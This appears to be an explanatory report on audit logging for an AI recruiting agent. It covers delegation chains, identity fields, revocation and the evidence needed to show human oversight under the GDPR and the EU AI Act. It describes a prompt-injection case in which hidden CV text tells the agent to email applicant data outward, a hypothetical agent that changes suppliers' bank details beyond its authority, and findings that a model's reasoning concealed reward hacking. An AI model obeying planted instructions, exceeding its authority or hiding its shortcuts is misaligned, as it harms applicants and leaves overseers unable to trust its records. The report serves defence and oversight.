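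If A-1042 asked E the same question, E would have to tell her when the agent and the recruiter opened her file, and for what purpose each time. V's log therefore needs to include a purpose that E can connect to each look-up. According to the judgment, log data show the "frequency and intensity" of look-ups, which helps a person check the stated purpose. If the agent opened her file 40 times because of a fault, E should be ready to explain this.

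E could normally withhold the recruiter's name. But if A-1042 had good reason to believe that the recruiter was a former partner who had opened the file out of curiosity, E would have to weigh A-1042's need for the name against the recruiter's rights, and might have to reveal it.

The agent has no privacy rights, so E has no comparable reason to conceal that software opened the file. V is outside E's staff and receives the data as a processor, so E should name V as a recipient. E should also name M if the data reached it.

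Practice varies on disclosing employees' names. Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files* describes an approach in which controllers generally disclose the identity of the employee who made a search, with exceptions. This seems more generous to applicants than the CJEU's approach. E should check its own authority's practice before telling recruiters that their names will stay confidential.

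Recruiters can also make access requests. Their approvals and typed instructions may be their personal data, but an instruction about A-1042 is also partly her personal data. V's log must let E find and separate these entries. Otherwise, E may have to search thousands of entries by hand to answer one request without disclosing other people's data.

### Whether accountability justifies logging everything

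There is a serious argument for recording every prompt, output and tool call in full, because E has the burden of proof and cannot know which question A-1042 or an authority will ask. As with Article 12 of the AI Act, an entry's relevance may become clear only later, and E can delete excess data but cannot recreate an entry it never made. The AEPD's passage on traceability offers some support, since it describes logs of the information that all reasoning processes handled, the sources they accessed and the services they used.

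Accountability under the GDPR means demonstrating compliance with the principles in Article 5(1), including data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. A controller cannot demonstrate compliance with these principles by keeping a log that breaches one of them. A possible future need for the data is also too vague to count as a specific purpose. The AEPD advises controllers to log only the information essential for adequate traceability and security, and to set expiry periods.

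Minimisation limits the personal data in a log, but not the number of events it can record. Suppose the agent makes 15 model calls per applicant, each containing the full CV. For 120 applicants, a log of complete prompts would hold 1,800 CV copies. If each entry instead referred to one protected copy of the applicant's CV, V could log all 1,800 calls while storing only 120 CVs.

References solve most of the problem, but if A-1042 corrects her CV and E overwrites the old version, the reference leads to a document the agent never read. E would need to keep the earlier version for as long as it could justify and limit access to people handling complaints. E also needs to log some model outputs in full, such as the finding that A-1042 had 26 months of experience, because E could not otherwise explain the decision.

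The minimisation reply is the stronger one for complete prompts and the model's intermediate text. It is much weaker for short records of tool calls, proposals and approvals, which contain little personal data and help answer foreseeable questions. For any field in between, E should be able to name the question the field would help answer, and that question should be more likely to arise the more sensitive the field is.

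The AEPD's guide does not bind authorities in other countries. The UK's data protection authority, which is outside the EU, had already published a similar analysis of agents, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. E and V should treat such guides as informed advice on applying the GDPR, not as a list of mandatory fields.

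### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The GDPR may change before V's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut compliance costs. The AI Act amendments became law in July 2026. The GDPR amendments are in a separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, and are not yet law.

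The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the next stage is a trilogue, in which the Council, the Parliament and the Commission negotiate a common text. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

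Several parts of the Commission's original proposal would affect agent records. The contract exception in Article 22 could apply even if a person could have made the decision, which would make it easier for E to automate rejections. Controllers could refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. They would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach to the authority, and would only have to report breaches likely to cause a high risk. E would still need to record the facts of every breach, because the duty to document them is in a separate paragraph.

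The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council's position keeps the current definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council would clarify the rules on pseudonymisation. Under the current definition, the GDPR still covers a log in which V has replaced names with applicant numbers that E can trace.

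The proposal has met strong criticism. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that the Council's version creates "massive loopholes for AI". Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), published by netzpolitik.org, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and a recruiter could do the same if E used the agent's log to judge her performance. E and V should design their records for the current GDPR, because the proposal's final text and start date are still unknown.

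## Recording who acted and on whose authority

Many systems record only one "user" for each event. For the rejection of A-1042, vendor V could record the recruiting agent, the account the agent used to reach the database, employer E or the recruiter. Each answer would be partly right, but an investigator who finds only one of them may not be able to work out the others.

### Four identities behind one action

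V can avoid this problem by giving each identity its own field.

| Identity | Definition | Field | Value for the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting software | The program that made the tool call, down to the running copy | Agent ID and instance ID | V's recruiting agent, copy SA-3108 |
| Credential | The key, token or account that the database accepted | Credential ID | Token T-9031 |
| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acted for | Principal ID | Employer E |
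| Answerable person | The person who must answer for this use of the agent | Accountable person ID | E's head of recruitment, HR-03 |

The recruiter is not in the table. She gave the instruction on E's behalf, so her user code belongs in the record of that delegation, and her approval has its own record.

The four identities change at different times. V's software may replace the token every hour while the agent stays the same. The agent may work for E in the morning and another employer in the afternoon. If E's head of recruitment leaves in March, February's records should still lead to her, not her successor. Naming her gives an investigator someone to ask but does not transfer E's legal duties to her.

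The credential field should contain an identifier and never the key or token itself, because anyone who read the log could use a key or token stored there. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs. It also argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, instead of a person's login.

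None of the three frameworks prescribes these four fields, but each gives a reason to record at least one of them. The AI Act's traceability standard supports identifying the software, and its duty to assign human oversight supports naming a person. The SOC 2 access criteria support recording the credential, and the GDPR's rule on documented instructions supports recording the principal.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, that reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation for high-risk systems. Article 12 of the AI Act concerns how a system functioned and does not mention authority, so this is a plausible inference rather than a stated requirement.

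### Why an agent's name does not identify what acted

Suppose V's agent proposes an interview for one applicant on Friday 11 February 2028 and a rejection for an identical application the following Monday. The agent has the same name on both days, but any of five of its parts could have changed.

| Part | Possible effect of a change | Friday | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Extracts different text from a CV | 5.8.2 | 5.8.2 |
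| Model | Assesses the same experience differently | M-4.1 | M-4.1 |
| System prompt, V's standing instructions to the model | Treats something new as a weakness | 42 | 43 |
| Tool list | Gives the agent another source of information | 17 | 17 |
| Policy, the rules that allow or refuse tool calls | Blocks a file the agent could open before | 9 | 9 |

These five versions form a version set. Only the prompt changed between the two sets, so it is the first thing to test. It may not be the cause, since a model can give different answers to the same input.

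Version numbers are reliable only if people update them. If an engineer edits prompt 43 without renumbering it, two different texts have the same label. V can solve this with a configuration hash. Its software puts the exact text of the prompt, tool definitions and policy into one file, along with the code version and model identifier. It then computes the file's hash, a short fixed-length value that changes if anything in the file changes, even a comma.

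Each record needs only the hash, but V must also keep the file, because nobody can recover the text from a hash. Without the file, an investigator would know that something had changed but not what. The software also has to put the file's contents in the same order every time, or a reordered tool list would look like a new configuration.

V should record the hash with every model call, because a configuration can change during a run. If V released prompt 44 at 10:20, the agent would have assessed applicants under different instructions before and after that time.

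The hash cannot cover everything. Company M's model runs on M's servers, so V has to trust the identifier M supplies. A tool can also change while its description stays the same, which Surapani and colleagues call implementation drift. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the tool's provider signs each version of the definition, but the signature does not prove that the tool still matches it. If V's agent keeps notes from earlier vacancies, V needs to record those notes as inputs to the run.

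*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) asks when an agent that changes over time still counts as the same one. For audit purposes, V can keep one agent ID and use the hash to show changes. Whether the agent should keep its permissions is a separate question. Surapani and colleagues argue that adding a tool should require a new approval or a new scope, because the agent can then do more even though its code is unchanged. V could require this for changes to tools and policy, but not for minor edits such as spelling corrections.

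### A delegation chain for one degree check

If the recruiting agent asks V's background-check agent, which verifies certificates, to confirm A-1042's degree with her Swiss university, the authority for that check passes through two links.

| Field | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | D-701 | D-702 |
| Parent link | None | D-701 |
| Grantor | Recruiter REC-14, for E | Recruiting agent, copy SA-3108 |
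| Recipient | Recruiting agent, copy SA-3108 | Background-check agent, copy BC-55 |
| Scope | Read R-77 files; order degree checks; propose outcomes; after approval, update status and email the applicant | Read A-1042's name and certificate; ask the university to confirm the degree |
| Start | 14 February, 09:00 | 14 February, 10:05 |
| Expiry | 14 February, 18:00 | 14 February, 10:15 |
| Revocation | None | None |

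At 09:00, the recruiter signs in and types "screen the applicants for R-77". V's software checks her role, translates the instruction into a list of permitted operations and records D-701. Her instruction describes a goal and does not mention universities. V should store both her words and the resulting scope, because a dispute may depend on whether the scope was a fair reading of them. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for a similar separation between human intent and agent execution.

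At 10:05, the recruiting agent requests the degree check. Ordinary code in V's software, not the model, must determine whether the request fits within D-701 and issue D-702. Model output stating that the recruiter had consented would not be evidence that she had.

The background-check agent then contacts the university, and V's software attaches D-702 to the record of that call. An investigator can follow D-702's parent link to D-701 and from there to the recruiter and E.

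Each link must grant no more than its parent and expire no later. Engineers call this "attenuation". It means the background-check agent cannot change A-1042's status, even though the recruiting agent can after an approval.

The revocation field is empty when a link begins. If someone later withdraws the authority, V should add a separate record of the time, the person and the reason, and leave the original grant unchanged.

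### Authority that ends before the agent uses it

An agent has authority for an action *a* at time *t* only if every link in the chain is in force and covers the action:

sᵢ ≤ t < min(eᵢ, rᵢ) and a ∈ Sᵢ, for every link i

Here sᵢ is the start of a link, eᵢ its expiry, Sᵢ its scope and rᵢ the time of any revocation. If nobody has revoked the link, only the expiry applies.

Suppose E takes the recruiter off R-77 and revokes D-701 at 10:08, but the background-check agent contacts the university at 10:09. D-702 was valid when V's software issued it at 10:05 and does not expire until 10:15. The token therefore works, and the university answers. The call still has no authority behind it, because D-701, the first link, was revoked a minute earlier.

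The times of the call and the revocation are enough to establish this. To explain why it happened, an investigator also needs to know when V's software last checked the status of the chain. If it checked at 10:06 and reuses each answer for five minutes, the call relied on outdated information. If it checked at 10:09 and allowed the call anyway, V's access control is faulty.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks the authority and the age of its status information each time someone relies on that authority. These checks could slow the agent down, so V might reserve them for calls that change a record or send data outside.

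Authority can also outlast its task. If the recruiter closes vacancy R-77 at 15:00, D-701 would still be valid until 18:00, so V's software should treat closing the vacancy as revoking D-701.

V also has to keep identity entries for agents it no longer uses. Surapani and colleagues suggest four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent can no longer act, but its entry remains, so an investigator can still find out what BC-55 was.

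### What existing identity systems establish

Surapani and colleagues find that no type of credential is sufficient on its own. The table applies their analysis to V's records.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | What V still has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it | The caller had the key | Software, principal and task |
| OAuth token, a credential for delegated access to a service | The token allows certain types of access | The task and any further delegation |
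| OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard | Who signed in | Whether that person authorised this action |
| SPIFFE, an identity system for running programs | Which program made the call | Whom it acted for |

They also compare three ways of building agents against seven requirements, including attribution, narrowing of authority and tamper-resistant records. In the first, agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting models to tools, with OAuth controlling access. The OAuth token does not include the identity of the person behind the request. In the second, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, every call can be traced to a service role but not to a person. A second agent there works under the role's permissions rather than a narrower grant for the task.

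The third arrangement involves agents in two companies that share no identity provider or log store, and it meets none of the seven requirements. Because this arrangement is hypothetical and the ratings of the other two rely on documentation, the comparison identifies gaps in design but does not measure how often companies fail to trace an action.

In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% of organisations said they could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The exact figure deserves some caution because Strata sells identity software and Surapani and colleagues are unsure whether the sample is representative.

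NIST is working on the same problem. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should last only for one task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

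NIST is more optimistic about existing standards than the survey, arguing in its August post that OAuth and SPIFFE already offer a starting point for identifying agents and limiting their access, although they will need to evolve. This is compatible with the survey's main criticism, that the credentials do not identify the task or the person behind it. V can use existing standards for access and keep the delegation chain in its own records.

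NIST (2026) announced in September that it had finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. It also plans a practice guide on agent identity with example implementations.

### When the agents belong to different companies

If V buys the degree check from company B instead of using its own agent, V's log contains D-702, B's log contains B's job number, and the university's log contains only B's credential. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no standard makes the logs of companies in such a chain consistent, gives them compatible formats or lets an investigator cross-reference them.

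NIST's project may not fill this gap soon. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside an enterprise and initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources. AIMS, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers more of the problem, including delegation and audit. Surapani and colleagues reported in August that no IETF working group had adopted it, but Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, now lists it as work of the IETF's group on identity for software that runs across several systems. It is still a draft, and the field is unsettled enough that Flanagan found two independent proposals both named AAuth.

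V can close much of the gap by contract. It could send D-702 with each request and require B to store that identifier and return its own job number. The contract should also set a deadline for each company to report a revocation. V does not need to tell B who the recruiter is, since B only has to know that E authorised the check and that V can identify her if necessary.

B may also want proof that the chain is genuine. *HDP* (2026) proposes a protocol in which each agent adds a signed record of its delegation, so that B could check the chain without contacting V. But a signature shows only that the holder of a key delegated the authority, as Surapani and colleagues point out. It cannot show that the recruiter expected the agent to contact a university in Switzerland when she asked it to screen applicants.

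### A scheduled run that no person started

Suppose V's agent screens new applications at 02:00 every night. The record should give the schedule as the trigger and E as the principal. The first delegation link is the approval of the schedule, for example by E's hiring manager on 10 January, expiring on 31 March. Recording the user as "system" would leave an investigator with nobody to ask, and naming the last recruiter who signed in would be false.

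If the manager leaves on 1 February, her approval does not necessarily lapse, because she gave it on E's behalf. But E needs to name a new answerable person from that date, and V's software could suspend the schedule until E does.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that runs unattended on a reused account with broad permissions and no named sponsor. It places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details, and auditors notice only two weeks later. A delegation link that covered only matching requests and placing orders would have made the first change of bank details recognisable as unauthorised. Software that enforced the link could have blocked that change.

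### A shared service account

Separate accounts are not always possible, because E's database might be old software that allows V only one account. V could then store that account's password only in a gateway. The agent and V's engineers would each log in to the gateway with their own credentials, and the gateway would record who made each change.

This does not help with changes made before V installed the gateway. For those, V should enter "unknown" in the software field, even if the agent was probably responsible. If the agent made 950 of the 1,000 changes under the account in one week, attributing all of them to the agent would hide the engineers' 50 changes. Those may include the manual corrections that an investigator most needs to find.

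### An agent acting for two principals

Suppose A-1042 applies to employers E and F, which both use company B for degree checks. B's agent might ask the university once and send the answer to both employers. If the record had only one principal field, B would have to leave one employer out. *HDP* cites an OpenID Foundation warning that current protocols make it hard to represent an agent with several principals at once.

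The simplest solution is for B to make two enquiries and keep two records. If it makes only one, the record should list both principals with a separate delegation link for each. Suppose E's link ended at 10:08 and F's remained valid. An enquiry at 10:09 would have authority only from F, so B should not send the result to E. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a similar design, in which a shared agent remains available as long as one independent chain of authority is valid.

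The GDPR is another reason to separate the links. E and F are separate controllers, and E's instruction to check a degree does not allow B to use E's data for F.

### An instruction planted in a document

A CV could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the list of R-77 applicants to an outside address. If the agent followed it, all four identity fields would look normal. They would show V's agent using a valid token on behalf of E, with E's head of recruitment as the answerable person, but they would not show that the instruction came from the CV.

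Surapani and colleagues treat such planted instructions as a problem of authority. The agent may read the CV, but its text cannot authorise anything. V should therefore leave E in the principal field and record that the action was outside the scope of D-701. Entering the applicant as the principal would wrongly suggest that she had authority to give.

The survey gives a similar example, in which a calendar invitation contains an instruction for an agent to send salary information to an outside address. A control outside the model blocks the request because the user had only allowed the agent to read the calendar and the request came from an untrusted source. Neither reason depends on recognising the text as an attack. The email service could not have refused for these reasons, since it would have received only a valid token and an outside recipient.

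V's record of a refusal should therefore come from software with access to both the delegation chain and the documents the agent has read. The record should list the proposed action, the rule that blocked it, the link and those documents, with the CV marked as untrusted.

That list may not identify the cause, because V can record which files were in the model's input but usually cannot prove which passage led to the proposal. If the agent had read 40 CVs in one session, all 40 would be on the list. A separate session for each applicant would reduce it to one CV. Even then, E would not know who wrote the hidden text. A CV-writing service might have added it without the applicant's knowledge, so E should investigate before holding it against her.

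## Recording the action, the decision and the human review

An investigator who knows who took part in A-1042's rejection may still not know what the agent changed, which options it had, or whether the recruiter had a real opportunity to disagree. A single log line such as "rejected A-1042: insufficient experience" does not adequately record any of this.

### Actions, decisions and explanations

An action changes something, such as A-1042's status in E's database. A decision is a choice of one option over others, such as proposing a rejection instead of an interview. An explanation gives a reason for the decision.

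Each can occur without the other two. If the recruiter refuses the proposal, the agent has made a decision but A-1042's status stays the same. A faulty script might change the status even though nobody decided to change it. A model can also generate a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced its output.

| Entry | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Type | Change status |
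| Action | Target | A-1042's application for R-77 |
| Action | Parameters | From "under review" to "rejected" |
| Action | Result | Database confirmed the change |
| Action | Error | None |
| Decision | Option chosen | Propose rejection |
| Decision | Alternatives | Propose interview; refer to recruiter |
| Decision | Policy applied | Criteria for R-77, version 3 |
| Decision | Inputs relied on | CV, version 2; degree check |
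| Decision | Confidence | 0.82, generated by the model |
| Explanation | Reason given | 26 months of payroll experience found; 36 required |
| Explanation | Source of the reason | V's code, which compared the two numbers |

The recruiter's approval is a second decision and needs its own entry. V can also use the action fields for tool calls that only read data.

The recorded result should come from the program that did the work, not from the agent's statement. If the email service doesn't respond, V should record a timeout instead of a failure, since A-1042 may have received the message. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format submitted to the IETF, has separate values for timeouts and failures.

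Sharif's draft protects privacy by storing only a hash of a tool call's parameters, so V would have to keep the parameters themselves in a separate protected store, which the draft allows.

Even complete action fields don't record the authority behind an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract it. The decision entry and the delegation link have to provide that information.

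Alternatives are easy to list when ordinary code chooses between three options. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that neural networks keep no separate list of the alternatives they considered, so logging alone cannot recover one. Asking the model afterwards would only give V more generated text. V should instead record the options its software offered the model.

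V would have to compare past confidence scores with the results of careful reviews to find out whether proposals the model scores at 0.82 are right 82% of the time. *Article 14 at runtime*, a community post on a European Commission platform, argues that risk scores also need a range. A score of 0.4 is much more informative with a range of 0.35 to 0.45 than with a range of 0.15 to 0.85. If V cannot test its scores, it may be better not to show them to the recruiter, who might trust them too much.

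Solozobov's schema has ten required fields, including the decision's identifier, its output, its time and whether a person overrode it. It does not require inputs, alternatives or confidence. The required fields might be enough for sorting emails, but E could not explain A-1042's rejection with them alone.

### Records written before and after an action

A record written after an action can show what happened, but it cannot prove that the action had to pass a check first. V's software might change A-1042's status and then look for the approval, and the log could look the same as if it had checked first. A record written before the action can show that the software had authorised the change, but not that the change succeeded.

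Sharif's draft, dated August 2026, has a mandatory "record phase" field, which can be "pre_execution", "post_execution" or "concurrent". The "concurrent" value suits long-running actions. Software must make a pre-execution record of any decision to refuse an action or pass it to a person. In high-risk systems, it must also make one before every action that changes something outside the agent, normally followed by a second record of the result.

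These rules come from the draft. Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify when a system must write an entry. The draft is also unreliable on the Act itself. It gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk logging duty and cites a fourth paragraph of Article 12, which has only three.

Suppose V's agent tries to change A-1042's status at 10:29:50, two minutes before the recruiter approves the rejection. V's gateway blocks the change and writes a decision record with the outcome "denied" and the phase "pre_execution". The draft's reason code "SEQUENCE_VIOLATION" fits because the agent attempted the steps in the wrong order. There is no second record because nothing ran. An auditor can confirm that the change didn't run by checking E's database, where the status should remain "under review" until 10:32:05.

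In the draft's example of an approved action, a gateway records the decision "approve" for a £500 payment under a named payment policy, with the outcome "success". Here "success" means only that the payment may proceed. The record of the payment itself has the phase "post_execution" and refers to the approval. Its outcome is also "success", so anyone who counts payments by searching for "success" will count this one twice.

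In the same example, the record of an earlier sanctions check has the phase "pre_execution" but includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which the software could not have known in advance. Whichever program writes the record also sets the phase, so the label alone is weak evidence of when the record was written. V would have stronger evidence if its gateway released a tool call only after a separate store had confirmed that it held the first record.

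Missing or contradictory records are useful too:

| Records found | Possible cause | What V should do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action, but no result | The software or the log failed partway | Check E's database to see whether the change happened |
| Result, but no approval beforehand | The action bypassed the gateway, or the first record is missing | Treat the action as unauthorised until V finds the approval |
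| Refusal beforehand, followed by a successful result | The block did not work, or someone approved a later attempt | Look for a later approval; if there is none, investigate a control failure |

### Whether to log the model's written reasoning

V could store the model's intermediate text, which engineers call a chain of thought, and label it as the reason for each proposal.

The text may contain evidence that exists nowhere else. If the model wrote "two-year gap, probably unreliable" before it proposed rejecting A-1042, E would learn of a possible bias that a list of criteria might not reveal. The text is also easy to lose. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) argues that an agent's reasoning disappears when its session ends, and includes that reasoning in its proposed logs for coding agents. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agent conversations,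 argues that people answerable for an agent need to understand its decisions afterwards.

The main objection is that the text may omit what drove the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. Google looked for reward hacking in a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut to a good score without doing the task properly.

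| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer, when they were probably becoming more common. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the fall in mentions.

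V cannot tell from these figures how often company M's model leaves out its real reasons. Even at the end of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned almost 64% of the hacks, so it was still a useful source of leads. But a lack of suspicious text is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and V may not know whether M's training put similar pressure on its model.

When researchers at the AI company Anthropic investigate misbehaviour by models, they read the model's reasoning but treat it cautiously. They also examine which alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. Rerunning A-1042's CV with the missing payroll job added is the same kind of check.

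The AI Act does not expressly require V to log this text. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) finds that the word "reasoning" does not appear in the Act's documentation and record-keeping provisions for high-risk systems.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, proposes replacing the raw text with a structured rationale that states what the agent had authority to do, which constraints it checked and why it selected a tool. A model could invent these statements too, so Solozobov wants them tied to checks by ordinary code. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a similar record of a claim, its evidence, the tests, anything missing and the verdict. The paper claims that this record lets people find where an error arose, but not that it makes the verdict correct.

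V should therefore fill the reason field with facts it can check, such as the 26 months its software found and the 36 months E required. If V keeps the model's reasoning, it should label the reasoning "model-generated text", limit access to it and delete it sooner than the decision record. Sharif's draft stores only a hash of the reasoning, as it does with tool parameters.

### What would show that the recruiter could oversee the agent

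Article 14 of the AI Act requires V to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

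The article lists no log fields, but V and E would struggle to show that oversight was possible if the only entry were "REC-14 clicked approve".

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why such an entry is insufficient. A person could intervene only if they had the authority and enough time to use it at the moment of the decision, so a record has to show whether they had both. Janssen considers Article 14 a stronger basis for this argument than Article 12, and does not claim that such a record is enough to comply. Janssen also describes an experiment to test whether expert panels reach better findings with richer records, but gives no results.

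For the recruiter's review, the evidence might look like this:

| Question | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could she understand the proposal? | Her job title | The findings on her screen; access to the CV; training on the agent's known errors |
| Did she have time? | The time of her click | When the proposal appeared, when she decided, and how many others were waiting |
| Could she refuse? | A policy allowing refusals | Her permissions at that moment; the options on her screen; earlier refusals that took effect |
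| Did she use her own judgement? | A high number of approvals | Reasons in her own words; corrections; results on test cases |

If the recruiter approved 30 rejections between 10:15 and 10:32, she spent about 34 seconds on each. That may be enough to confirm that someone lacks a mandatory licence, but probably not to find a payroll job that the agent missed on page two of a CV. A longer time would not prove that she reviewed carefully either, because she might have left the screen open while doing something else. Solozobov accepts that nobody can tell from records alone whether a human intervention was substantive or ceremonial.

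E could learn more from test cases, for example by adding ten invented applications, each with a clearly wrong proposal, to the recruiter's queue over a month. If she corrects nine, her other approvals become more credible, but if she approves nine, E has a serious problem even if her average review takes five minutes. E should tell recruiters that it uses such tests and keep the invented applicants out of its real statistics. None of the three sets of rules requires this method.

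The screen can also make refusal harder than approval. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a 200-word explanation, the recruiter is formally free to refuse but has a reason not to. V should keep each version of the screen so that an investigator can see whether refusing was harder.

The approval must also be unambiguous. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) observes that a person's logged reply could be information, a choice or an authorisation, and that the log often cannot show which. If the agent asks "Shall I continue with A-1042?" and the recruiter types "yes", she may only want it to finish the assessment. A button labelled "Reject A-1042 for R-77" avoids this problem.

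*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, tests separately whether a reviewer can disregard, override and reverse an output in the time available. V's agent does badly on reversal because it emails A-1042 two seconds after changing her status at 10:32:05. A recruiter who notices a mistake can restore the status but cannot recall the email. V could hold rejection emails for 30 minutes and record any cancellations.

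Solozobov's schema requires the reviewer's identity and reasons only when a person overrides a model's output. If V treats an unchanged approval as "no override", it could leave both out for 117 of 118 proposals. Unchanged approvals are the reviews most likely to have been a formality, so V should record the reviewer's identity and reasons for every review.

The reviewer's identity can also be missing for technical reasons. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system identified the customer organisation but not the individual reviewer. The paper treats this as a gap under Article 12(3)(d), which applies only to remote biometric identification. For a recruiting agent, the better reason to fix it is that E must know who reviewed a case to show that the person had the necessary training and authority.

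The same evidence would help E show whether a rejection was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The interaction-trace schema

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are "conformance-insufficient" when people and high-risk AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, poor delegation, weak oversight or uncorrected misunderstandings.

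The paper proposes a minimum logging schema with six kinds of information. It illustrates the schema with an invented hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to compensate him.

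The entries below are inferences about how the six fields would apply to the recruiting agent and to the Canadian case.

| Field | Vacancy R-77 | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The agent hands the proposal to the recruiter, whose approval lets it continue | The chatbot answers without passing the question to staff |
| Declared and observed role | V describes the agent as an assistant, but recruiters accept almost every proposal | The chatbot offers general help, but the customer relies on it for refund terms |
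| Oversight checkpoints | The approval screen | No employee checks the answer before the customer sees it |
| Repair episodes | The recruiter corrects a missed job | Staff later admit that the answer was misleading |
| Grounding signals, or signs of shared understanding | The recruiter confirms that part-time payroll work counts | The answer links to a page that contradicts it |
| Final decision ownership | The recruiter, acting for E | The airline |

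The declared and observed roles are the most useful addition for V. A monthly comparison of proposals and outcomes could show that an "assistant" had in effect become the decision-maker, which no single record would reveal.

The paper's legal claim is less certain than its practical advice. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor operation, a requirement that could cover a breakdown in oversight. But the article does not mention roles, repairs or ownership, and a provider could reasonably argue that some of this information belongs in other documents. An invented workflow can show how the fields fit together, but it can't show whether investigators would find more errors with them. V could adopt the fields that answer a likely question about R-77 without accepting that Article 12 requires all six.

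### Decisions spread over several logs

So far, our example has used one record for the decision to propose rejecting A-1042. In practice, one component may extract her work history, a second agent may fail to confirm her degree, and M's model may combine the results. Each step can affect the proposal and be recorded in a different log.

In the April 2026 paper that proposes structured rationales, Solozobov identifies three problems with systems of this kind:

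- **Decision diffusion:** the outcome emerges from many smaller decisions, so there is no single point to record.
- **Evidence fragmentation:** each agent keeps its own logs in its own format, often without a shared identifier.
- **Responsibility ambiguity:** the agent that assigns a task cannot see how another agent did it, while the second agent does not know the wider purpose.

Solozobov then rates how easily four kinds of system can supply six properties of a decision. Multi-agent systems get the lowest ratings.

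| Property | Information | Rating for multi-agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Inputs and circumstances | Partly available |
| Logic | The rules or model behind the output | Opaque |
| Boundary | Thresholds, and links to other systems | Unavailable |
| Quality indicators | Confidence and quality of the data | Opaque |
| Override or escalation | Intervention by a person or higher authority | Unavailable |
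| Time | Time, order and protection against changes | Partly available |

None of the six is fully available, compared with five for systems that follow fixed rules, three for systems that combine a model with rules, and one for older machine learning systems with human review.

V can still keep useful records. The ratings are one researcher's analysis, cover only the evidence that a system produces without additional logging, and exclude agents with fixed patterns of delegation. V's code determines when the recruiter must approve an action, so V can easily record overrides. "Boundary" is hard to interpret because Solozobov's schema uses it for links between systems, whereas the ratings are based mostly on decision thresholds. V can record the links even if it cannot find a threshold inside M's model.

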